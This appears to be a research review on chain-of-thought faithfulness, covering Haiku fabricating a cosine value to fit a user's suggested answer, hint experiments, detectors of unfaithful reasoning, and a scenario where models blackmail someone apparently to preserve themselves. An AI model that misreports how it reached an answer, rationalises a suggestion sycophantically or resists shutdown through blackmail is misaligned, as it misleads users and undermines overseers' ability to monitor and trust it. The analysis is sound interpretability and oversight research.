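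Dividing the suggested answer by 5 can also be a legitimate part of a check. A user who has worked something out by hand may want a second opinion, and the model could reply that the cosine must be 0.8 if the answer is exactly 4. It would then have to find the cosine from the angle or admit that it can't. Comparing the two values could show that the user's answer is wrong, whereas Haiku's 0.8 was derived from that answer and would match it even if it were wrong.

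A model can also work backward from a goal without being misleading. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku used the same general strategy to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are already active at the line break, and they influence the words that lead up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they activated a feature for "green", the line ended in "green". These interventions worked only at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

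In the cosine problem, a reader would take 0.8 as evidence for 4, so the written reasoning makes the suggested answer appear to have support that it lacks. A poet who picks the rhyme first doesn't mislead readers this way, because they don't take the rest of the line as evidence for the last word. The next section discusses whether the model's written reasoning amounts to deception.

### Two meanings of "motivated reasoning"

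Lindsey and colleagues describe the cosine case as motivated reasoning, meaning that the model tailors its steps to arrive at the answer a person suggested. Because this is a claim about how the model chose its steps, establishing it requires evidence about the model's internal computation.

Mirtaheri and Belkin use the term more loosely. They introduce it as rationalising a predetermined answer, but in their experiments they classify cases only by the model's final answers with and without the hint. They apply the term if the model switches to the suggested answer, "resistant" if it keeps its original answer, and "aligned" if it gives the suggested answer both times.

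By this definition, a model that copies a letter from a metadata tag shows motivated reasoning even if it had not settled on an answer before it started to write. So does a model whose argument drifts towards the suggested answer through many slightly biased sentences. The definition also misses some backward reasoning. Suppose that without a hint, Haiku would have guessed 0.8 and then answered 4. If it got the same 0.8 in the hinted run by working backward from the user's answer, the case would still count as aligned.

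The labels are still useful for measuring how often a hint changes the answer. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's datasets, the models resisted the hint most often on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and switched much more often on commonsense questions. This fits the contrast between the square root and the cosine, since a hint should have less influence where the model can work out the answer itself. But the datasets differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show how the models produced their reasoning.

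Barez and colleagues also discuss the cosine case together with the classic hint experiments, under the heading of bias-driven rationalisation and motivated reasoning. But the mechanism found in Haiku may not explain those experiments. Rates of unacknowledged hints, such as those Anthropic measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, include cases where the hint affected the answer by any route, and nobody has measured what share of them involve backward reasoning.

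### What the case leaves open

The evidence comes from a handful of prompts that the researchers call "somewhat artificial". It can't show how often Haiku reasons backward, or whether it does so in long arguments with no single number to aim for.

Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear guess about what they would find. They knew the hint was suspicious and the cosine was the step to examine. Someone auditing an unfamiliar response would have to choose which of many tokens to examine, without knowing whether the prompt contained a hint. According to Anthropic, understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of only tens of words, while modern reasoning models write thousands of words.

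A graph may also omit important computation. This affects the claim that Haiku guessed the unhinted cosine more than the claim that it reasoned backward from the hint, because the first relies on finding no calculation, while the second relies on features that the researchers found and tested. For the same reason, Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no problem in a model with their current methods would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

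The graph holds the attention weights fixed, so it does not explain why Haiku attended to the user's answer. The researchers suggest that features related to sycophancy or to using hints may be involved. Opinion heads like those Chen and colleagues found in smaller models would be natural candidates to look for, although those models answered without written reasoning.

No one appears to have published a reproduction of the cosine case on another model. Researchers have reproduced other parts of the work, including the Dallas question. Anthropic has also used its open tools to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. These results support the general method, but they don't show that other models reason backward from hints.

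The behavioural half of the experiment would take little effort to repeat. Researchers could give a model many functions it can't evaluate, suggest several answers for each, and check whether the intermediate values change to fit the suggestions. They could then trace the model's computation only in the cases where this happens.

Models may also work backward from their own answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports rates of post-hoc rationalisation, or justifying an answer after the fact, of 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. It also describes models using subtly illogical steps to make speculative answers to hard maths problems look rigorously proven. Models could produce such steps by reasoning backward from their own guess, as they do from a user's suggested answer. Researchers could confirm this only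 by examining the model's internals, and Haiku's cases would be a good place to start because attribution graphs have already been built for that model.

### Detecting wrong steps from their graphs

Lindsey and colleagues ask whether unfaithful reasoning has internal signatures that generalise across prompts. If it does, software could look for them without a person reading each graph. In the closest early attempt, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier called CRV to tell correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones, rather than faithful steps from unfaithful ones.

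They replaced each feed-forward layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a transcoder and built an attribution graph for every reasoning step. They then reduced each graph to a fixed list of numbers, in three groups:

- Overall statistics, such as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token.
- Statistics about the features, such as their average activation, their influence on the output and the layers they belong to.
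- Measures of the graph's shape, such as how densely its nodes are connected.

The classifier learns which combinations of numbers tend to accompany errors. It doesn't use the features' labels, so it would not look for something like "divide by 5". For arithmetic and for Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false), a program supplied the correct training labels. For GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, a larger language model judged each step and the researchers reviewed many of its labels by hand.

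The table gives the AUC and the share of correct steps that CRV flags if the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones:

| Task | CRV's AUC | Best other method's AUC | Correct steps flagged by CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

CRV had the highest AUC on all three tasks, and on arithmetic its advantage held as the expressions got longer. But it would raise far too many false alarms to be useful on its own. Only 20 in 10,000 Boolean steps were wrong, and catching 19 of them would mean also flagging about 7,900 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues also say that their method requires too much computation for practical use, and they present it as a scientific instrument.

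The other methods included simple probes trained on the model's average activations during a step. On arithmetic, these probes reached an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Probes have done much better in several hint studies, so a better-designed probe might close part of the gap without using graphs.

To see what CRV relies on, the researchers removed one group of numbers at a time. On arithmetic, the AUC fell from 0.925 to 0.883 without the feature statistics, to 0.896 without the overall statistics and to 0.909 without the measures of graph shape. The measures of shape contributed least on this task, although the paper describes the signatures of error as structural.

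The signatures also transfer poorly between tasks. On GSM8K, a classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUC of 0.57, although both tasks involve calculation, and one trained on Boolean expressions had an AUC of 0.44, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance (0.65, 0.91 and 0.71), but that classifier had seen examples of every task it was tested on. If errors in arithmetic look different from errors in word problems, there is little reason to expect all backward reasoning to share one signature.

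Zhao and colleagues used a flagged step to correct the model's evaluation of 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the researchers traced it to a highly active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was not active enough. These corrections show that individual features can cause a wrong step, but they are weaker evidence for the classifier's signatures, because suppressing multiplication left addition as the obvious alternative and the researchers had to interpret the feature themselves.

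Even a perfect detector of wrong steps would not reliably find backward reasoning. It would flag Haiku's 0.8 because the cosine is wrong, but it would also flag wrong guesses and accidental errors. The premature multiplication by 7, for example, is a mistake, but the model wrote down the operation it performed, so nothing suggests that the step is unfaithful. The detector would also miss backward reasoning that gives the right value, since a model could derive the correct cosine, 0.755, from a suggested answer of 3.776.

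### Detecting unfaithful chains of thought

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIE-Scorer, a detector that compares a representation of the model's computation with a representation of its written reasoning. It treats a large difference between the two as a sign that the reasoning is unfaithful.

Tracing every token of a long chain would take too much computation, so the method selects a few tokens from each sentence where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the sentence's meaning or the model's later predictions. It then builds a small attribution graph for the sentence, and a neural network converts this graph into a vector. A second vector, meant to represent the written sentence, is the average of the model's layer 15 activations over the sentence's tokens.

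This gives two sequences of vectors for the whole chain. The software turns each into a graph whose nodes are sentences, linking each sentence to the next and adding links between similar ones. It then finds the best match between the two graphs and calculates a distance s, which in simplified form is:

s = α × difference in links + (1 − α) × difference in content

The distance s is learned from chains that human annotators judged faithful or unfaithful. Training reduces s for the faithful chains. For the unfaithful ones, the training penalty is max(0, m − s), which pushes s up to at least a margin m. If m is 1 and an unfaithful chain has a distance of 0.3, the penalty is 0.7. A large distance therefore means that the chain resembles those the annotators called unfaithful, but not necessarily that its text fails to match the model's computation.

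Shen and colleagues tested the method on chains that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote for logic puzzles (LogicQA), factual questions (TruthfulQA), algebra problems (AQuA) and specialist biology questions (HLE-Bio). F1 is a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, and the best competing method varies from column to column:

| Dataset | CIE-Scorer's accuracy | Best other accuracy | CIE-Scorer's F1 | Best other F1 |
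|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | 69.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0% | 68.0% | 71.5% | 67.3% |
| AQuA | 77.0% | 73.7% | 72.8% | 70.3% |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0% | 70.2% | 79.7% | 76.2% |

CIE-Scorer has the best results throughout, but its F1 gains are only 1.4 to 4.2 points. The paper reports an accuracy gain of 5.4 points on AQuA, but its results show 3.3. A later table also seems to swap the AQuA and HLE-Bio columns. CIE-Scorer's accuracies are all whole percentages, which would fit test sets of 100 chains. If so, its lead on AQuA is about three chains. Many of the competing methods' accuracies are not whole percentages, so the researchers may have tested those methods on different samples.

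CRV, which Shen and colleagues retrained for this task, reached 68% on TruthfulQA and 63% on AQuA but ran out of memory on the other two datasets. CIE-Scorer traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens. Removing the network that converts the attribution graphs into vectors lowered its accuracy by 7 to 13 points, which suggests the network extracts something useful from the graphs. But the comparison doesn't include a classifier trained only on the layer-15 activations. This control matters because those activations are part of the model's computation, so the "external" side could contain much of the information the detector needs.

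The annotators distinguished post-hoc reasoning, which justifies an answer the model has already chosen, from chains whose steps don't properly connect to the question or the answer. Post-hoc reasoning correlated more strongly with differences in content (0.58) than with differences in links (0.22). Disconnected chains correlated more strongly with differences in links (0.61) than in content (0.24). Backward reasoning is closest to the post-hoc type, but the result is less promising for detecting it because the annotators judged chains by observable signs of unfaithfulness, not by evidence about the model's computation. A chain that states a cosine, multiplies it correctly and reaches the user's answer might show no such sign.

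The detector partly transfers to other subjects. On LogicQA, a detector trained on biology questions had 1.036 times the F1 score of one trained on LogicQA itself, and a detector trained on TruthfulQA had 0.905 times that score. Transfer was weakest for mathematical reasoning, the one area where researchers have traced backward reasoning in detail. When AQuA, a set of math problems, was either the training or the test set, most of the ratios were below 0.5.

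Researchers could get better labels from experiments like the one on Haiku by varying the suggested answer across many calculations and labeling a step as backward if its value changes with the suggestion. They would also need examples where the model calculates, guesses or checks, and examples where backward reasoning happens to give the correct value. A detector that still worked on new kinds of problems, without seeing the suggested answers, would be much better evidence of a general signature than one that agreed with people who read the text.

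## When a traced hint shows that the stated reasoning misreports

To call a chain of thought unfaithful, researchers need more than evidence that a hint caused the answer. A model can follow a hint and still write down considerations that really helped to produce the answer. The argument from a traced hint to a misreport has four premises:

1. The hint changed the answer.
2. Identified internal states carried the hint's influence.
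3. The chain of thought presents other grounds as what produced the answer.
4. Those grounds did not produce the answer, or did not produce it alone.

The conclusion is that the chain of thought misreports where the answer came from.

The words "or did not produce it alone" make the argument incomplete. Almost every answer has several causes, including the wording of the question and the order of the options, and nobody expects a model to list them all. If the chain implies only that its grounds contributed, omitting another cause doesn't make the chain false. The conclusion that the chain misreports follows only if its grounds did not contribute as presented, or if the chain implies that nothing else contributed.

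"Faithful" has two readings here. On the looser one, a chain of thought is faithful if the grounds it states helped produce the answer in the way it presents them. A chain that fails this test misreports. The stricter reading also requires the chain to mention every influence that made a major difference, and a chain that fails only this added requirement is incomplete. Hint experiments that count how often the chain mentions the hint test the stricter reading, and only for the one influence that the researchers planted.

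### What evidence each premise needs

Repeated runs can show that the hint changed the answer, but only on average. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, calculate the smallest share of responses that a hint must have influenced, among those that give the suggested answer. If p is the probability of that answer:

minimum share = (p with the hint − p without it) / p with the hint

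If the hint raises p from 20% to 80%, the minimum share is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. This figure doesn't show which responses the hint influenced. Pairing single runs that use the same random seed can't either, because any change to the prompt slightly shifts the token probabilities and can lead to completely different text.

Patching, ablation and tested attribution graphs can show which internal states carried the hint's influence. The conclusion that the stated reasoning misreports could follow without this evidence, but the evidence helps connect an average effect to one particular chain of thought.

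The grounds that a chain of thought presents for its answer depend on what the text means, so no internal method can establish them. "I used a calculator" states how the model got a value, but most chains consist of statements about the subject, such as how many protons helium has, and only imply that these facts led to the answer. The judge models in hint experiments check whether a chain mentions or relies on the hint, but they do not check how strongly it implies that its other grounds were decisive.

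It is hardest to test whether the stated grounds contributed. Patching between the hinted and unhinted runs misses any grounds that affected both runs equally, so researchers have to change the reasoning itself or trace a step within it.

| Method | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs with and without the hint | The hint changed the answer | Which responses it influenced |
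| Token attribution and probes | Which tokens or states to test | Whether they had the suspected effect |
| Patching and ablation | Internal states carried the influence | Whether the stated grounds also contributed |
| Swapping or removing the reasoning | The reasoning affected the answer | Whether its words describe the computation |
| A tested attribution graph for a written step | Where that step came from | What the text implies about its origin |
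| Reading the text | What the chain presents as its grounds | What produced the answer |

### Four test cases

A hint can break a tie between two answers. Suppose a model picks (B) and (D) in 45% of unhinted runs each, and a hint that multiplies the odds of (B) by 4.5 raises its share to 79%. The chain of thought then argues for (B) with the considerations that had brought it close to half without the hint. Those considerations may well have contributed to the answer, so the chain can pass the looser reading. They explain why the model chose (B) over (A) and (C), while the hint explains why it chose (B) over (D) more often than before. If the chain calls (B) clearly better than (D), it misreports how close the choice was; otherwise it is incomplete.

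Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that a factor can have a systematic effect without being key to the computation, by repeatedly changing the answer when the options are almost equally likely. Partly for this reason, they ignore effects below 8 percentage points. The hint in the example has an effect of 34 points, well above that threshold.

A correct hint's influence is hard to measure when sound reasoning leads to the same answer. If a model answers correctly in 90% of unhinted runs and 98% of hinted ones, the hint produced at least about 8% of the correct hinted answers. The true share could be as high as 100%, because the model might copy the hint whenever there is one and work out the answer only when there isn't. Replacing the reasoning with dots doesn't settle this, because the model could fall back on the hint when the reasoning is missing, even if it normally relies on the reasoning.

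A graph of a key step would be more informative. If the model computed the step from the question, as Haiku did with the square root of 64, the stated reasoning may be accurate even though it doesn't mention the hint. If the model copied the answer from the hint and the steps had no effect, the argument is sound but misreports where the answer came from. The misreport may not matter to a reader who only wants to check the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a similar view, using the example of a model that recognises a diagnosis from similar cases but explains it with textbook knowledge that a doctor can verify. The misreport does matter if the reader takes the sound argument as evidence that the model would have rejected a wrong hint.

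**A hint that selects true considerations.** Macar and colleagues found this kind of influence with job applicants' names, which are not hints but can bias a decision in a similar way. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, keeping the résumé the same but changing the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They generated 500 chains of thought for each résumé and name, grouped similar sentences, and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each kind of sentence.

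Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified, for example, strongly favoured rejection. The candidate's apparent ethnicity and gender affected which considerations the model wrote down, and this helps explain the bias in its decisions. The researchers chose eight prompts where the model's answers varied, so the experiment doesn't show how common this is.

Each sentence in such a chain can be true and affect the decision, so the chain can satisfy the looser reading. But it leaves out why the model raised these considerations rather than others. This omission may do more harm than an obvious falsehood, because a reader who checks every sentence against the résumé will find nothing wrong.

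The argument is strongest for Haiku's cosine value of 0.8, which the model made up to fit the user's answer by dividing that answer by 5. According to the news article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the prompt asked the model to double-check the answer, so the user had good reason to take 0.8 as independent evidence.

Even here, the model may really have multiplied by 5. The misreport concerns the step before the multiplication, so the premises have to be about that step: the hint determined the value, tested features carried the hint's influence, the text presents the value as a property of the angle, and the angle did not produce it.

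### Leaving something out and getting something wrong

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* makes the main objection to inferring unfaithfulness from a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint. A transformer carries out many computations in parallel, so a chain of thought, which is a single sequence of words, has to compress the computation and leave most of it out. The blogger Nostalgebraist (2024) adds in *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* that people's explanations also omit influences on their decisions, and that listing them all might take an extremely large number of words.

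If every omission made an explanation unfaithful, no explanation in words could be faithful. It seems arbitrary to demand that the chain mention the hint, which stands out to the researchers because they put it there. Whether the chain mentions the hint does not establish how well it describes the rest of the computation.

The objection is correct that omitting the hint doesn't by itself prove a misreport. But the need to compress doesn't excuse every omission, because a good summary keeps whatever mattered most. Mentioning that a professor suggested (B) takes only a few words, and Anthropic found that chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average. If the hint changed the answer by a large margin, a chain that omits it fails the stricter reading, however well it describes everything else.

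Zaman and Srivastava offer several kinds of evidence that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. In one test, they train the model to forget a single reasoning step and check whether this changes the answer it gives without a chain of thought. A chain passes if forgetting any one of its steps changes that answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test passed, for every dataset and type of hint. A pass suggests that the answer depends on knowledge expressed in the forgotten step. But the hint may still be why the model used that knowledge, and one relevant step doesn't make the whole chain accurate.

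Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses to each question, kept those that gave the suggested answer, and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. For a professor's hint and k = 16, this chance was close to 90% in Gemma-3-4B and below 50% in two Llama models. For metadata tags and black squares, it barely rose with k in any of the three models. They argue that more attempts would not get a truly unfaithful model to mention the hint, so the rise with the professor's hint suggests that the explanations were incomplete.

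This inference is weak because, if responses ever mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k responses mentions it has to rise with k. If each response independently had a 13% probability of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%. With a probability of 0.1%, it would be under 2% and would look almost flat as k grows. Different rates of mentioning the hint could therefore explain both results. A mention in one response also doesn't make the other 15 more accurate.

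The judge model adds further uncertainty, because only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of all the chains that mentioned it. If it wrongly marked 5% of the chains that didn't mention the hint, the chance of at least one false mention in 16 such responses would be 56%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on chains that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions, so those tests don't depend on the judge.

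They also concede that repeated sampling can't distinguish a chain that leaves out part of the reasoning that led to the answer from one that describes one of several parallel computations while another used the hint. In the second case, the computation that the chain describes might have had no effect on the answer, and the chain would then fail the looser reading too. Their mediation results are better evidence against this possibility, since they show that reasoning that doesn't mention the hint can affect the answer.

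### The case for causal checks

Barez and colleagues also start from the model's parallel computation but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if a chain of thought can describe at most one of many pathways, readers should not rely on it as an explanation until causal tests support it. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 medical papers.

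In one of their examples, Haiku adds 36 and 59, and its attribution graph shows one pathway that estimates the sum alongside others that calculate it. Asked how it got the answer, Haiku describes the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the 1. Unless the graph omits this procedure, Haiku did not use it. The example involves no hint, and Haiku gives the explanation after the answer, but it shows that a model's account can be false, not just incomplete.

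Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought: its steps must follow sound rules, affect the answer, and disclose the relevant causes, though they need not match the computation one-to-one. The first condition is a poor test of whether the chain is an accurate report, because a model can accurately report unsound reasoning, as Llama may have done when it multiplied by 7 too early.

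Researchers could use three proposed methods to check whether the written steps affect the answer. They could remove or reword steps, train another model to recognise chains of thought that influenced the answer, or patch the activations behind each step. Reworded steps may be unlike anything the model would write, which could distort its behaviour.

Macar and colleagues found evidence of this problem in a scenario where models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect. Sentences with similar meanings sampled from the model had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. If removing or replacing a step changes nothing, the reason may therefore be the way the step was edited.

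Patching avoids rewriting the text, but it doesn't show that the words describe the computation. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and cite experiments in which meaningless filler, such as dots, helped models solve problems. The activations at a reasoning step could likewise matter regardless of the words in it. To establish a misreport, researchers also have to know what the activations represent, which the attribution graph showed in the cosine case.

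The two papers differ less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful, and they also recommend causal tests. The papers differ mostly on what to assume when nobody has run such tests. In that case, an unmentioned hint that changed the answer justifies calling the chain incomplete, but calling it a misreport requires evidence about the reasons it does state.

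### When the model needs its reasoning

In their framework, Jia and colleagues point out that an answer can depend on a chain that omits important information from the prompt. This is a reason to doubt that researchers can trust a chain whenever the model needs it. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring becomes possible if the model needs the chain. They attributed known failures to tasks where the model could answer without reasoning, so that the chain might only justify an answer it had already computed.

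Bürger and colleagues tested the claim on a difficult task in which Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses using 22 facts about each patient. They removed one fact at a time and sampled up to 2,000 chains for each version. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model's probability of giving the correct diagnosis without it was below 1%.

In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never gave either fact as a reason. The judge model counted a fact only if the chain used it in the reasoning, because chains often begin by restating everything in the prompt. The judge agreed with human labels 93% to 95% of the time, so its errors are unlikely to explain the result. The researchers also found clear failures for age and sex in a second medical dataset.

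The reasoning might be necessary for one part of the task while the fact affects the answer separately. For example, a model might need to convert laboratory values in writing but use the patient's age only when it picks the diagnosis. To test this, the researchers took reasoning written without the fact and found the point where the model had settled on an answer. They then added the fact to the prompt while keeping the vectors behind the reasoning fixed. The fact's direct effect on the answer, measured with the reasoning fixed, was only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

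Most of the influence therefore passed through the reasoning, either in its words or in the vectors behind them. Even if the model can't use a fact without its reasoning, the fact may not be stated there as a reason. This fits the idea of nudged reasoning, in which small biases accumulate over many sentences.

These chains are incomplete, but they don't necessarily misreport. Normal ranges for some laboratory values may differ between men and women, and the model might apply the right range without mentioning the patient's sex. A statement that a value is too high would then be true and would have contributed to the diagnosis. Bürger and colleagues list this as one possible explanation. The patient's sex might also subtly bias the reasoning, or the model might reason about it internally without writing it down. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

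A patient's sex is also legitimate medical evidence, unlike a planted suggestion. The closest result for hints comes from two smaller models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-4B. On some exam questions, each model gave the suggested answer when it wrote a chain of thought but almost never when it didn't. The chains still mentioned the hint less often than they should have, given its influence.

Bürger and colleagues expect chains of thought to become reliable when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on the factor in question. This fits the earlier finding that models rarely follow a hint without mentioning it if they have to do a calculation to use it. A hint that only names an answer letter requires no such work, so the chain may not mention it even when the model needs the chain for the rest of the question.

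### What deception would require

Anthropic compares hint experiments to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. If the student writes out a derivation and leaves out the note, we call this dishonest because we assume the student knows where the answer came from and chooses to hide it. Backward reasoning in a model supports neither assumption. A claim of deliberate deception would need at least two further findings:

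- While the model writes its account, it has an internal representation that the account is false.
- This representation helps to select what the model writes, so changing it changes the account.

It would also help to show that the stated reasoning depends on who the model expects to read it, for example that the model names the hint when the prompt says nobody will read the reasoning. Without this evidence, it remains possible that the representation affects the text but doesn't serve to mislead anyone.

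The features found in the cosine case represent numbers, a division and its result. They explain why Haiku wrote 0.8, but none of them represents 0.8 as a false value for the cosine. The graph may have missed such a feature, but that possibility is not evidence that the feature exists.

Other traced cases also fail to show that the stated reasoning misreports. Probes can recover the suggested answer while a model writes its reasoning, but this shows only that information about the hint is present. The attention heads that Pandey linked to both sycophancy and lying respond to whether a statement is false, not to whether the model's account of its own reasoning is false.

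The gap Young found between reasoning and final replies looks more like concealment. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and 0.0% of its replies, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 97.8% and 5.3%. But the models may omit the hint because developers trained them to keep replies short. Researchers could check this by counting how often replies omit other, harmless details from the reasoning. If replies omit the hint no more often than those details, there is no need to suppose that the model is hiding it.

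Statements of a bad motive are also weak evidence of intent. In the blackmail scenario, models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When Macar and colleagues resampled the text to remove such sentences, the idea stopped coming back after only about one to four attempts, and its absence barely changed the decision to blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more influence. The stated motive may therefore have been a justification for a decision that had other causes, so a chain of thought can also make a model look more calculating than the evidence supports.

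*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden nudges may produce some harmful behaviour but do not permit complex scheming. This is plausible for plans that a model can only work out in writing. The argument is less reassuring about small deceptions, since inventing one intermediate value takes little planning.

Researchers could test for deception more directly by instructing a model to give false accounts of how it obtained a value, then looking for features that are active in those cases but not during ordinary mistakes. If the same features were active while Haiku wrote 0.8, and suppressing them made it write that it had divided the user's answer by 5, the case for deception would be much stronger. If suppressing them didn't change the account, their activity would show only that the model represented the falsehood, not that this determined what it wrote.
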